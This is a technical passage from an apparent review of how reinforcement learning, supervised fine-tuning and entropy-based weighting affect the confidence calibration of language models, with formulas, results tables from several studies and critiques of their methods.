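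A related argument about whole reasoning paths comes from Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. If $\mathcal{Y}^+$ is the set of paths that end in a correct answer, the expected reward is

$$J=\sum_{y\in\mathcal{Y}^+}\pi(y\mid x),$$

where $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability of path $y$. This is linear in the probabilities, so it has a maximum at a corner, where a single correct path has all the probability. A model with such an extreme preference will tend to keep it on slightly different questions, where the same path may lead to a wrong answer.

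Ma and colleagues conclude more than the mathematics proves. A model that takes each of ten correct paths with probability 0.1 earns the same reward as one that always takes a single correct path, so the reward alone doesn't force the model onto one path. The training process is more likely to cause the narrowing. Xie and colleagues point out that repeated updates can turn even one path's slight advantage into near-certainty.

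Most of the experiments on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) use an algorithm called *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). It samples several answers to each question and computes an advantage for each,

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-m}{s},$$

where $r_i$ is the answer's reward and $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If six of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. A correct path that the model already favors appears in more of the samples, so the model gets more updates in its favor.

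Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B this way on math problems and tested it on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. Across five math tests, ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.248 because accuracy improved, but their measure of overconfidence, which counts only groups of answers whose confidence exceeds their accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

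That last increase is hard to interpret. Under the published formula, the overconfidence measure can't exceed ECE because it omits some of ECE's terms. The reported value does exceed it, which suggests that the researchers averaged over only the overconfident groups. Accuracy on the AIME problems also rose by 15 percentage points, more than average confidence did. The harm to an effort rule is clearer from the narrower spread of scores and the worse ranking, with AUROC across the five tests falling from 0.796 to 0.749.

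### Comparing the training methods on the same data

Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B separately with SFT, GRPO and DPO, on the same questions for 1,600 steps each. The table gives averages over seven tasks.

| Version | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

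The starting model had already gone through reinforcement learning, and more GRPO didn't repair its calibration. Both GRPO and DPO reduced ECE, but Xie and colleagues attribute this to better accuracy, since most confidence scores stayed close to 0 or 1. Because of the model's earlier training, the experiment can't show how much damage GRPO does to a calibrated model.

Xie and colleagues sorted a GRPO-trained model's trivia answers into ten equal groups by confidence. The fifth-lowest group had an average confidence of 0.011 and was 44% right, while the next group had an average confidence of 0.959 and was 67% right. Confidence on these questions came from the model judging its own answers, and GRPO rewarded it for judging correctly. The best strategy under that reward is to say "Yes" whenever the answer is more likely right than wrong, so we would expect confidence to jump near 50% accuracy.

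DPO caused a different problem. On trivia questions with documents to consult, the most confident tenth of answers was 98.9% right after SFT but only 88.5% right after DPO. A rule that directs effort to uncertain answers would miss these errors. The preference pairs Xie and colleagues used may have contributed, because the rejected answer in the math and trivia pairs was blank. Such pairs teach a model to prefer answering over not answering, which does little to help it tell right answers from wrong ones.

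### When the answer follows written reasoning

Written reasoning can make the probability of the final answer useless as a confidence signal. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, measured confidence as the probability of the token that states a decision, such as "Safe" or "Unsafe". They fine-tuned three Qwen3 models on 500 examples of either commonsense questions or content moderation. These are the results for the largest, with 8 billion parameters:

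| Version | Commonsense accuracy | Commonsense ECE | Moderation accuracy | Moderation ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 80.5% | 0.168 | 81.8% | 0.173 |
| SFT | 81.3% | 0.060 | 88.1% | 0.039 |
| GRPO | 83.8% | 0.148 | 88.8% | 0.107 |
| GRPO with a calibration loss | 82.4% | 0.106 | 88.5% | 0.071 |

SFT models were also better calibrated than GRPO models on a moderation test from outside the training data, with an ECE of 0.068 against 0.135. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because the GRPO models reasoned before deciding, while the SFT models gave their decision directly.

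Reasoning may account for much of the difference. Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 answers per question from the models before fine-tuning. The decision token had a probability above 0.99 in 95% to 99.9% of these answers, depending on the model and task, so reinforcement learning had almost no answers with lower confidence to reinforce.

They then replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that had led to a different decision. The model switched to that decision in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. The final token's probability therefore measures how clearly the reasoning points to a label, but indicates very little about whether the reasoning is right. If a model reasons before answering, a developer should compare token probability with a separate self-evaluation or with agreement among several complete attempts.

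The calibration loss in the last row applies to the decision token only, while GRPO trains the reasoning. If the decision is right, the loss pushes its probability toward 1, and if it is wrong, toward an equal split among the options. This reduced ECE for all three models on all four datasets, at little or no cost in accuracy on most of them. The targets do build in some overconfidence, however. For a decision with $K$ options that is right with probability $p$, the loss is lowest when the chosen option has the probability

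$$p+\frac{1-p}{K}.$$

For a yes/no decision that is right 70% of the time, that is 0.85.

### Repair by supervised fine-tuning

Xie and colleagues started from a model that had already gone through reinforcement learning, so their SFT run also tests whether SFT can repair calibration. It cut the average ECE from 0.163 to 0.034. It also improved the ranking of answers by confidence, which a simple rescaling of the confidences would not do.

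The researchers trained the model on its own correct answers. For grade-school math, they sampled several solutions and kept the first that reached the right answer. For trivia, they sampled until an answer matched a reference. Training on the model's own math solutions raised its accuracy from 92.5% to 94.6%, whereas training on the solutions supplied with the dataset lowered it to 83.1%. Xie and colleagues think the supplied solutions disrupted the model's usual way of reasoning.

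For math and trivia, the model trained on its own correct answers and on self-evaluation examples with both right and wrong answers, so it practiced saying "No" as well as "Yes". The four classification tasks used the ordinary dataset labels. Training only on correct answers would leave out the examples that most directly teach a model to recognize its errors. Repeated training on a model's own answers can even harm calibration, as it did in the small model that Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque trained for five rounds.

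The repair also let the developer control how often the model looked up documents for trivia questions by changing the confidence cutoff, which had hardly affected lookups before. After SFT, raising the cutoff from 0.10 to 0.90 increased the share of questions with a lookup from 1.6% to 83.5%. At a cutoff of 0.70, the model looked up documents for 58% of questions and achieved 95% of the possible gain in accuracy.

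SFT also helps when the review budget is fixed. Based on Xie and colleagues' group figures, reviewing the least confident tenth of answers on BoolQ would catch 39% of the errors after SFT, compared with 29% before. On trivia without documents, where there are far more errors than reviews, the share rises only from 18% to 20%.

The main weakness of this evidence is that Xie and colleagues tested the repaired model on the same seven tasks they had trained it on. The test questions were new but of the same types, so the results don't show whether the repair would hold for other types, such as legal questions.

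### Adding calibration to the reward

Developers can also reward accurate confidence during reinforcement learning. The best-known method is Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), which Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed. The model reasons, answers, analyzes its uncertainty and then states a confidence $q$. With $a=1$ for a right answer and $a=0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

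$$R=a-(q-a)^2.$$

The second term is the Brier score, so for an answer that is right with probability $p$, the expected reward is highest at $q=p$, where it equals $p^2$. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right, though this can fail with a score whose penalty has no upper limit, such as the logarithmic score.

At a given confidence $q$, RLCR gives a right answer $2q$ more reward than a wrong one, so the difference is 1.8 at a confidence of 0.9 but only 0.2 at 0.1. Before any rescaling of the rewards, RLCR therefore already pushes hardest toward correct answers where the model is confident. A developer who adds weight to low-confidence cases should check how the two effects combine.

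Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one of the two necessary paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They compared RLCR with ordinary RLVR on held-out HotpotQA questions and on six other datasets.

| Model and signal | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other tasks, ECE | Other tasks, AUROC |
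|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR, verbalized confidence | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR, answer probability | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| RLVR, separate classifier | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR, verbalized confidence | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR nearly eliminated calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA, but on other tasks stated confidence was still off by an average of 0.21. That error is too large for a fixed confidence cutoff, though the AUROC of 0.68 would make stated confidence useful for choosing which cases to review first. The gains also varied by model. ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.38 to 0.09 in OLMo-2-7B, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 in Qwen3-8B.

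The first two rows of the table come from the same RLVR model. Its verbalized confidence ranked answers no better than chance, while the probability of its answer had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly better than RLCR's 0.69. The comparison is somewhat unfair to verbalized confidence, because RLVR didn't train the model to state its confidence and the researchers elicited it by adding a prompt after the answer. Still, it shows that a model with a bad verbalized score can retain some information about its errors. A developer with access to token probabilities and a fixed review budget might not need to retrain the model.

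Answer probability was much less useful on math, where Damani and colleagues measured an AUROC of only 0.52 after RLVR. This is consistent with Yaldiz and colleagues' finding that, after long reasoning, the model assigns the final token a probability close to 1. Ma and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.749 on their math tests using token probabilities across the generated sequence, which may reflect uncertainty from earlier in the reasoning.

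RLCR's improvement came mostly from the training rather than the prompt. Asking the ordinary RLVR model to analyze its uncertainty reduced ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip this analysis, its ECE was 0.09, and its responses shrank from 249 tokens to 113.

The choice of dataset can hide the damage. On commonsense questions, their RLVR model looked well calibrated because it always reported confidence between 85% and 100% and happened to be right about 90% of the time.

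### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

Ma and colleagues argue that a reward combining accuracy and calibration puts the two in conflict. More confident reasoning paths tend to be more accurate, so shifting probability toward them raises the average confidence of a model that is already overconfident. Their proof of the effect on calibration error assumes that the model's accuracy stays fixed. In practice, accuracy would also rise and narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy, so the conflict is less inevitable than the proof suggests.

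Their solution is Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO). The tokens of the reasoning and answer receive a reward for correctness, and the tokens that state the confidence receive a separate reward,

$$R_c=-\left|q-\bigl(\lambda m+(1-\lambda)a\bigr)\right|,$$

where $m$ is the share of right answers in the group of samples for that question and $\lambda$ sets how much the group counts. If six of eight answers are right and $\lambda=0.5$, the target confidence is 0.875 for the right answers and 0.375 for the wrong ones. The group's accuracy makes the target less noisy than a simple right or wrong.

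Across the five math tests, the DCPO model had an accuracy of 60.8% and an ECE of 0.128. When Ma and colleagues removed the separation, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258. This result is better evidence for the method than the proof is. RLCR's ECE in the same comparison was 0.139, so DCPO's advantage over RLCR was mainly in accuracy. DCPO's reward isn't a proper scoring rule, because reporting the median of the possible targets minimizes expected absolute error. In the example above, a model that couldn't tell its right answers from its wrong ones would get the highest expected reward by reporting 0.875 for all of them, although only 75% are right.

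A more complete separation is to train uncertainty estimation without changing the answers. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) generated the answers first, then trained a LoRA adapter on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct only to estimate uncertainty. The adapter can't affect accuracy because the developer can switch it on after the model has answered. For the training target, the researchers sampled several answers to each question, measured how much they differed in meaning, and used labeled data to convert this measure into a probability of error.

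On factual questions like those in training, ECE was 0.072 with this target and 0.157 with a reward based on the Brier score. The gap was much larger on grade-school math, which the training didn't include, with an ECE of 0.032 for this target and 0.333 for the Brier reward. The untrained model scored 0.322 on math, so the Brier reward didn't improve calibration there. The two trained versions ranked math answers about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.667 and 0.669. The choice of target therefore matters much more for a fixed cutoff than for a fixed budget, at least in the one model that Jenane and colleagues tested.

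Damani and colleagues had less success with a separate stage. They took their finished RLVR model and trained only its uncertainty analysis and stated confidence, using the Brier score. ECE on HotpotQA fell to 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53. They suggest that the model was a poor starting point because RLVR had left too little variety in its outputs. If so, developers who train confidence separately may do better to start before reinforcement learning narrows the model's answers, though no experiment here tests that directly.

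### Whether RLCR costs accuracy

Damani and colleagues report that RLCR matches the accuracy of ordinary RLVR. Ma and colleagues later disputed this for at least some models, as did Lee and Lee (2026) in *RL-ARC*. The table compares their results.

| Source | Model | Test | RLVR accuracy | RLCR accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Three math sets | 72.9% | 72.7% |
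| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Five math sets | 60.4% | 56.5% |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B | Six math sets | 56.9% | 54.8% |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B | Six math sets | 66.6% | 66.0% |
| Lee and Lee | Llama-8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | Six math sets | 59.5% | 52.1% |

RLCR had lower accuracy in every row, by 0.2 to 7.4 percentage points. Much of the loss that Ma and colleagues found may come from asking the model to state its confidence. When their ordinary GRPO model also had to do this, its accuracy was 57.4%, which reduced the gap to 0.9 points.

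Some individual tests showed larger differences than that small gap. Compared with the GRPO model that stated its confidence, RLCR did better on the three easier math sets and worse on the two AIME sets, scoring 32.8% against 40.0% on the 2024 problems. An AIME set has only 30 problems, so this is a difference of about two. RLCR also did worse on LiveCodeBench v5, a programming test, where it solved 26.7% of the problems against 32.0% for GRPO. It seems plausible that RLCR loses accuracy on hard problems, but there is little evidence for it.

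Lee and Lee's results suggest that the starting model matters more. Qwen3-8B lost almost nothing, while the Llama model lost over 7 points. On tasks outside the training data, RLCR was more accurate than RLVR for both models, by 3.8 and 1.7 points. Lee and Lee's own method, which adds a second confidence figure for the reasoning, raised the Llama model's math accuracy to 56.7%.

None of these comparisons is neutral, because Damani and colleagues proposed RLCR and the other two groups used it as a baseline for their own methods. The results suggest that RLCR slightly reduces performance on the trained task, but a larger drop is possible and worth checking for. A fair check would compare RLCR with an RLVR model that also has to state its confidence, and would report results on the hardest problems separately.

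### How far this carries to frontier systems

Nearly all the fine-tuning experiments used open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, many of them from the Qwen family. Nakkiran and colleagues tested models up to 72 billion parameters and found that the calibration of base models didn't depend much on size. Rewarding only correctness also gives models an incentive to become certain, whatever their size. Larger models could therefore have the same problem, but the experiments don't show how severe it would be.

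Frontier developers also don't publish enough about their training to settle the question. Their reinforcement learning may run much longer than the roughly 120 steps in Ma and colleagues' math experiment, and it may already include rewards for calibration or a final round of SFT. Calibration also seems to differ between frontier systems. In the test from *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, GPT-5.6 Sol's most confident answers were right much less often than its stated confidence implied, while Claude Fable 5's confidence was close to its accuracy. Extensive training after pretraining evidently doesn't have to ruin calibration. The small-model results are a reason to test a frontier system, but they don't predict what the test will find.

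### When to measure again

A developer should measure the signal again after any change to the model's weights or to how it produces its answers and confidence, before applying an old cutoff to the new version. Such changes include a round of SFT, which can repair or damage calibration, and changes that involve no training, such as turning on step-by-step reasoning or rewording the confidence prompt.

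Checking the uncertainty signal only after training is too late if the effort rule uses it during training. Xie and colleagues recommend tracking both ECE and AUROC throughout. For RLVR this takes little extra work, since the automatic check already marks answers right or wrong, and the developer only needs to run it on a fixed set of held-out problems at each checkpoint.

When a task has no automatic check, people have to label the answers, so the developer can first watch for changes that don't require labels. At each checkpoint, the developer can run the same set of prompts and record the average confidence, its spread and the share of answers below the cutoff. In Ma and colleagues' run, the average rose by about 0.1 and the variance fell to about a sixth of its starting value, and both changes would have been visible without labels. The model may also have become more accurate, so such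 a shift is a reason to label a new random sample before using the rule for further decisions. The signal can become less accurate even when these measurements stay stable, so the developer should also label a sample at the end of each training stage.

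## Adjusting regularization and update strength by uncertainty

Regularization is anything in training that keeps a model from fitting its examples too closely or moving too far from its starting point. Its strength is usually a single number that the developer picks by trying a few values. An effort rule varies that number by example, token or answer, so the fair test is whether it outperforms the best single number.

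### Softer targets for ambiguous examples

In ordinary SFT, the target at each position puts all the probability on the example's next token. *Label smoothing* spreads a share $v$ of it evenly over the whole vocabulary, which discourages the model from becoming certain. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Aware Learning for Language Model Alignment*, gave each example its own share:

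$$v_i=\min(\beta u_i,\,0.99),$$

where $u_i$ is the example's uncertainty score and $\beta$ makes the average share equal a fixed value such as 0.1. For three examples with scores of 1, 2 and 3, $\beta$ is 0.05 and the shares are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15. A math solution gets a strict target, while advice on a breakup, which has many good versions, gets a loose one.

The scores came from GPT-4, a stronger model than the ones being trained. They measure how open-ended the task is, which is closer to aleatoric uncertainty than to a gap in the trained model's knowledge, and they stay fixed during training. Wang and colleagues also tried the trained model's own perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under that model. This also improved on ordinary SFT, but by less.

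The main test trained Mistral-7B, a model from 2023, on 3,000 chat examples and 3,000 math problems. Compared with ordinary SFT, the method improved results by 10.62% on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat, and by 1.81% on math. Smoothing every example equally gave no improvement, so the gain seems to come from varying the smoothing strength between examples.

With a large vocabulary, a model that fully learned a smoothing share of 0.1 would put almost 10% of its probability on unrelated tokens at every step. One sample answer from the smoothed model contains the phrase "It's PalmarOS normal to feel hurt", where "PalmarOS" looks like a result of this.

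### Weighting single tokens

A model can have much more to learn from some tokens in an example than from others. In *Token-Level Uncertainty-Aware Objective for Language Model Post-Training*, Liu, Benjamin and Zador (2025) wanted to train on the tokens with the most epistemic uncertainty. They measured this uncertainty by running one model many times with random parts switched off and seeing how much the runs disagreed. That can take hundreds of runs, so they looked for a substitute that needed less computation. The loss on the correct token tracked epistemic uncertainty better than entropy did, while entropy was better for tracking aleatoric uncertainty.

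Their rule trains normally on the 25% of tokens with the highest loss. On the rest, the model learns to match the probabilities of a reference model:

$$L_t=\begin{cases}-\log p_\theta(x_t) & \text{if the loss is high,}\\[2pt] -\sum_x p_{\text{ref}}(x)\log p_\theta(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The reference is the same base model after ordinary SFT on the same data, so the method needs two training runs.

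Liu and colleagues tested models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. When they trained on only a quarter of the tokens, an arbitrary cutoff, picking those with the highest loss was the only method that consistently beat ordinary SFT on AlpacaEval, while picking by entropy or at random did not. But the models then got worse at other tasks, such as following formatting instructions, until the researchers added the reference term.

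The need for a reference term may come from how the rule selects tokens. Suppose a sentence can continue in two ways and the model correctly gives them 80% and 20%. Its loss is 0.22 when the common continuation appears and 1.61 when the rare one does. A cutoff between those values trains only on the rare continuation and pulls a correct estimate away from the truth. The weight $(1-q)^2$ in Ran and colleagues' scheme has a milder form of the same bias. If the weight counts as a constant in each update, the model settles where

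$$0.8(1-q)^3=0.2\,q^3,$$

which gives the common continuation 61% instead of 80%. A weight that depends only on entropy avoids this, because it is the same whichever continuation appears.

Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, use an entropy weight of this kind, and it weakens some of the updates that a high-loss rule would make strongest. Their concern is forgetting, the loss of general ability during training on a narrow task. They trace it to *confident conflicts*, tokens where the model is nearly certain of one continuation and the example has another, as when a model that expects "ball" must learn "truncated icosahedron". Such a token produces a very large update, which can overwrite what the model knew. The method, EAFT, multiplies each token's loss by

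$$\tilde H_t=\frac{H_t^{\text{top-20}}}{\ln 20},$$

the entropy over the 20 likeliest tokens, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 0.98 and two others 0.01 each, and the training example contains one of the 0.01 tokens. The loss is 4.6 and the weight is 0.04, so the token contributes 0.17. If the model spreads its probability evenly over ten tokens, the loss is 2.3, the weight is 0.77 and the contribution is 1.8. The weight $(1-q)^2$, where $q$ is the probability of the token in the example, would be 0.98 in the first case and 0.81 in the second, so it would barely reduce the loss where the model confidently disagrees with the example.

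The researchers trained three models on 19,000 math solutions written by a larger model. One comparison was SFT with a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from its original probabilities and has the same strength everywhere. Each cell gives the average score on math, then on three general tests.

| Model | Before | SFT | SFT with KL penalty | EAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 68.3 / 81.1 | 69.4 / 76.5 | 69.0 / 79.6 | 69.3 / 80.1 |
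| Qwen2.5-32B | 43.8 / 84.8 | 66.5 / 81.6 | 53.6 / 80.9 | 65.5 / 83.7 |
| GLM4-9B | 34.5 / 76.6 | 40.1 / 70.6 | 36.7 / 70.5 | 39.4 / 72.7 |

EAFT kept nearly all the gain in math and forgot less than SFT in all three models. On Qwen3-4B, the fixed penalty came within half a point of EAFT on both averages. Nearly all of EAFT's advantage over SFT on that model's general tests came from a single Chinese test of pronoun resolution. The fixed penalty did much worse on the 32-billion-parameter model, but the results show only one penalty setting per model, so a better-tuned one might close part of that gap. The main comparison also leaves out plain SFT at a lower learning rate, another simple way to limit forgetting.

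The shape of the weighting function mattered less than avoiding a hard cutoff. Squared, cubed and S-shaped versions all caused less forgetting than SFT. Dropping the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy also prevented forgetting, but math accuracy on Qwen3-4B fell to 65.6, below its score before training. Evidently, some of the tokens that contradict a confident model are among the most useful for training it.

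Diao and colleagues acknowledge that their rule preserves confident errors. For example, it would make an outdated fact harder to correct. It would probably also hinder the calibration repair that Xie, Liu and Yao achieved with SFT, since that repair needs strong updates where a model is certain and wrong. EAFT is therefore a poor choice when a developer has not yet checked the model's confidence.

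### Entropy bonuses in reinforcement learning

As reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) makes a model more certain, its sampled answers become alike, and under GRPO the model learns nothing from a group of answers that all earn the same reward. An *entropy bonus* counters this by adding $\alpha H$ to the training objective, where $H$ is the model's average entropy per token. The bonus has no effect if $\alpha$ is too small and makes entropy grow uncontrollably if $\alpha$ is too large.

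Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, tested a rule from He and colleagues that switches the bonus on only when entropy falls below a threshold $\delta$. At training step $k$,

$$\alpha_k=\begin{cases}c_k & H_k<\delta\\ 0 & H_k\ge\delta\end{cases}\qquad c_{k+1}=\begin{cases}c_k+\beta & H_k<\delta\\ c_k-\beta & H_k\ge\delta.\end{cases}$$

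The bonus grows while entropy stays too low. As written, $c_k$ also keeps falling while entropy is high, so an implementation should keep it from going below zero. Otherwise $c_k$ could be negative when the bonus switches on, and the bonus would push entropy further down.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 math problems and sampled 64 answers to each test question. The second column shows the average accuracy on five math tests, and the third shows the share of questions with at least one right answer among the 64.

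| Version | Math accuracy | At least one right | Programming accuracy | Final entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 44.99% | 71.26% | 12.37% | 0.018 |
| Same, with bonus below 0.2 | 43.05% | 72.12% | 7.16% | 0.197 |
| Same, with bonus below 0.366 | 45.35% | 73.75% | 6.31% | 0.309 |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 44.12% | 74.39% | 7.85% | 0.118 |

The rule controlled entropy well, but it changed math accuracy by −1.9 or +0.4 points, depending on the threshold. Accuracy on programming, which the training didn't cover, fell by almost half. The rule more clearly improved variety, since the model found a right answer to more of the questions. But updating the model once per batch of answers instead of four times did slightly better on that measure without any bonus. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same change raised math accuracy from 21.4% to 26.0%.

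Jin and colleagues also tried constant coefficients. A value of 0.001 slowed the collapse, while 0.002 made entropy rise steadily late in training. Larger coefficients made the model less overconfident. Their accuracy comparison doesn't include these runs, so it doesn't show whether a well-chosen constant would match the adaptive rule's accuracy.

A second result suggests that targeting specific tokens is less important. Entropy collapse comes mainly from tokens in answers with above-average rewards, because each update makes already likely tokens likelier. Clip-Cov, an existing method, skips updates on the tokens expected to contribute most to collapse. It reached 44.96% math accuracy, while skipping the same proportion of tokens at random from the above-average answers reached 44.88%. The same study's own method, which reduces the weight of all tokens in above-average answers whenever entropy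 is below a target, reached 45.66%. On Llama-3.1-8B, however, that method reached only 21.6%, far below the result with one update per batch.

Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, offers an explanation for why constant bonuses help so little in language models when they work well in robotics and games. Entropy is highest when every token is equally likely, so the bonus pulls probability toward the whole vocabulary, nearly all of which is wrong at any given point. Shen's bound on how far the trained model can fall short of the best one contains the term

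$$\lambda T\ln\frac{|V|}{|Y^*|^{1/T}},$$

where $\lambda$ is the coefficient, $T$ the maximum answer length, $|V|$ the vocabulary size and $|Y^*|$ the number of best answers. With one best answer, 1,000 tokens, a vocabulary of 150,000 and $\lambda=0.001$, the term is 11.9. If a right answer earns a reward of 1, a bound that loose guarantees nothing, although the actual harm may be small.

In a toy problem with 100,000 possible actions, the ordinary entropy bonus helped when 10 or 15 actions were optimal but not when five or fewer were. Shen's alternative, AEnt, calculates entropy over only the most likely tokens and adjusts the bonus's coefficient to keep that entropy within a range. It helped in the toy problem even when optimal actions were rare. Shen also reports consistent gains on several math benchmarks with models such as Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, whereas a constant bonus barely improved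 on plain GRPO.

Another approach changes the update but not the objective. *Entropy Regularizing Activation* (Kang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) looks at the most uncertain 20% of tokens in an answer, since most other tokens in ordinary language are nearly certain. If the average entropy of that 20% is too low and the answer earned an above-average reward, the method computes the update as though the model had been even more certain. This raises entropy because it weakens the push toward tokens that are already likely. A successful answer normally pushes its token up in proportion to one minus the token's probability, so if two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the pushes are 0.10 for the likely token and 0.90 for the rare one. Doubling the model's raw scores changes the probabilities to 0.988 and 0.012, and the pushes to 0.012 and 0.988. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Kang and colleagues report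 improvements over GRPO of 9.0% on AIME 2024 and 37.4% on AIME 2025, presumably in relative terms. To test the threshold itself, a developer would need to compare this method with a version that sharpens every successful answer equally.

### Giving uncertain answers more weight, or less

Entropy can also set how strongly training reinforces or discourages each sampled answer. In Sun, Guo and colleagues (2025), *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models with Intrinsic Exploration*, the weight of answer $i$ is its average entropy divided by the average for the batch:

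$$w_i=\frac{\bar H_i}{\bar H}.$$

Three answers with entropies of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 get weights of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. This is meant to keep the model exploring, because confident answers would otherwise dominate. The weights apply to right and wrong answers alike, so an uncertain wrong answer also gets a stronger push downward. Only the ratios between entropies matter, so entropies of 0.002, 0.004 and 0.006 would give the same weights, and the rule can't respond to a collapse in entropy that affects every answer.

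The full method, PREPO, also moves gradually from prompts the model predicts well to ones it predicts poorly. To isolate the effect of the entropy weights, Sun, Guo and colleagues compared PREPO with a version that used the same schedule but equal weights. With the entropy weights, average accuracy on four math tests rose from 36.8% to 39.6% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and from 34.4% to 35.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. The Qwen2.5-7B comparison is doubtful because all four baseline scores are identical to those the paper gives elsewhere for choosing prompts at random.

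Chawla, Salvi and Baidya (2026), in *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO*, do the reverse and discount tokens that follow uncertain ones. Their argument is that when a model has many plausible continuations, the one it happened to sample is poor evidence about which way to update. Token $t$ gets the weight

$$w_t=\exp\Bigl(-\alpha\sum_{s=1}^{t}\tilde H_s\Bigr),$$

where $\tilde H_s$ is the entropy at token $s$ divided by its largest possible value. The discount accumulates quickly. Early in one run, the average $\tilde H$ was 0.029 and answers had about 243 tokens. With $\alpha=0.5$ and entropy spread evenly, the last token, where the final answer usually is, would keep only 3% of its normal weight. A second version applies the discount only to answers with below-average rewards.

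The experiments give little reason to adopt the discount. On grade-school math with Qwen2.5-1.5B, final accuracy was 66.0% with no discount and 64.0%, 65.4% and 65.0% with $\alpha$ at 0.10, 0.25 and 0.50. Increasing the weight of uncertain tokens instead gave 63.4%. The selective version reached 68.6%, but it trained for 180 steps instead of 150, and its accuracy at step 150 was 67.0%. Each figure comes from a single run and has a margin of error of about 4 points.

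On the 3-billion-parameter model, all three methods finished between 84.6% and 84.8%. Chawla and colleagues list the untrained model at 83.1%, but they measured 84.6% and subtracted 1.5 points to allow for sensitivity to the prompt format. They also report that the selective version reduced the variance of the reward 3.6-fold, which is hard to trust because the variance figures for the two comparison methods are the same to four decimals at both model sizes. A discount based only on a token's position would be a useful control, because their discount always grows along the answer.

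The right direction for the adjustment may depend on whether the answer succeeded. In *ACPO*, Xie, You and colleagues (2026) located the first real mistake in failed solutions to competition problems and compared the entropy around it with that of a successful solution to the same problem. The two were similar before the mistake, but the failed solution became more uncertain afterward. Penalizing uncertain tokens in a failed answer would therefore mostly penalize tokens that came after the mistake. This evidence covers 64 solutions to only eight problems.

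The rule uses $\delta$, one minus the probability of the likeliest token. The update strength is roughly proportional to $3\delta$ in successful answers and $3(1-\delta)$ in failed ones. A token with $\delta=0.6$, where the model is uncertain, gets 1.8 in a success and 1.2 in a failure, while a token with $\delta=0.05$, where the model is confident, gets 0.15 and 2.85. Across six math and programming tests, the method averaged 36.4% with Qwen3-8B and 35.2% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 33.5% and 31.9% for the best competing methods.

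The ablations suggest that uncertainty weighting alone is not what helps. These are scores on the 2024 AIME for Qwen3-8B:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | 29.1% |
| Successful answers count double | 26.1% |
| Weights based on ordinary entropy | 26.7% |
| Weights based on $\delta$, held constant in each update | 27.3% |
| Full method | 34.3% |

The fourth version divides the weight between confident and hesitant tokens in the same way as the full method, yet it did worse than weighting all tokens equally. In the full method, the update also acts through $\delta$ itself when the sampled token is the most likely one, and most of the method's advantage depends on this. Each problem in this test is worth 3.3 points, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

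### Why the rules conflict

Researchers attach different meanings to the same entropy figure because they are trying to prevent different failures.

| Source | Strongest updates | Failure to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Examples with few acceptable answers | Certainty about one of many good answers |
| Liu and colleagues | Tokens with high loss | Effort spent on what the model already knows |
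| Diao and colleagues | Tokens where the model is unsure | Forgetting |
| Sun, Guo and colleagues | Uncertain answers | Loss of variety |
| Chawla and colleagues | Tokens before much uncertainty has built up | Noisy updates |
| Xie, You and colleagues | Uncertain tokens in successes, confident ones in failures | Blame for the wrong tokens |

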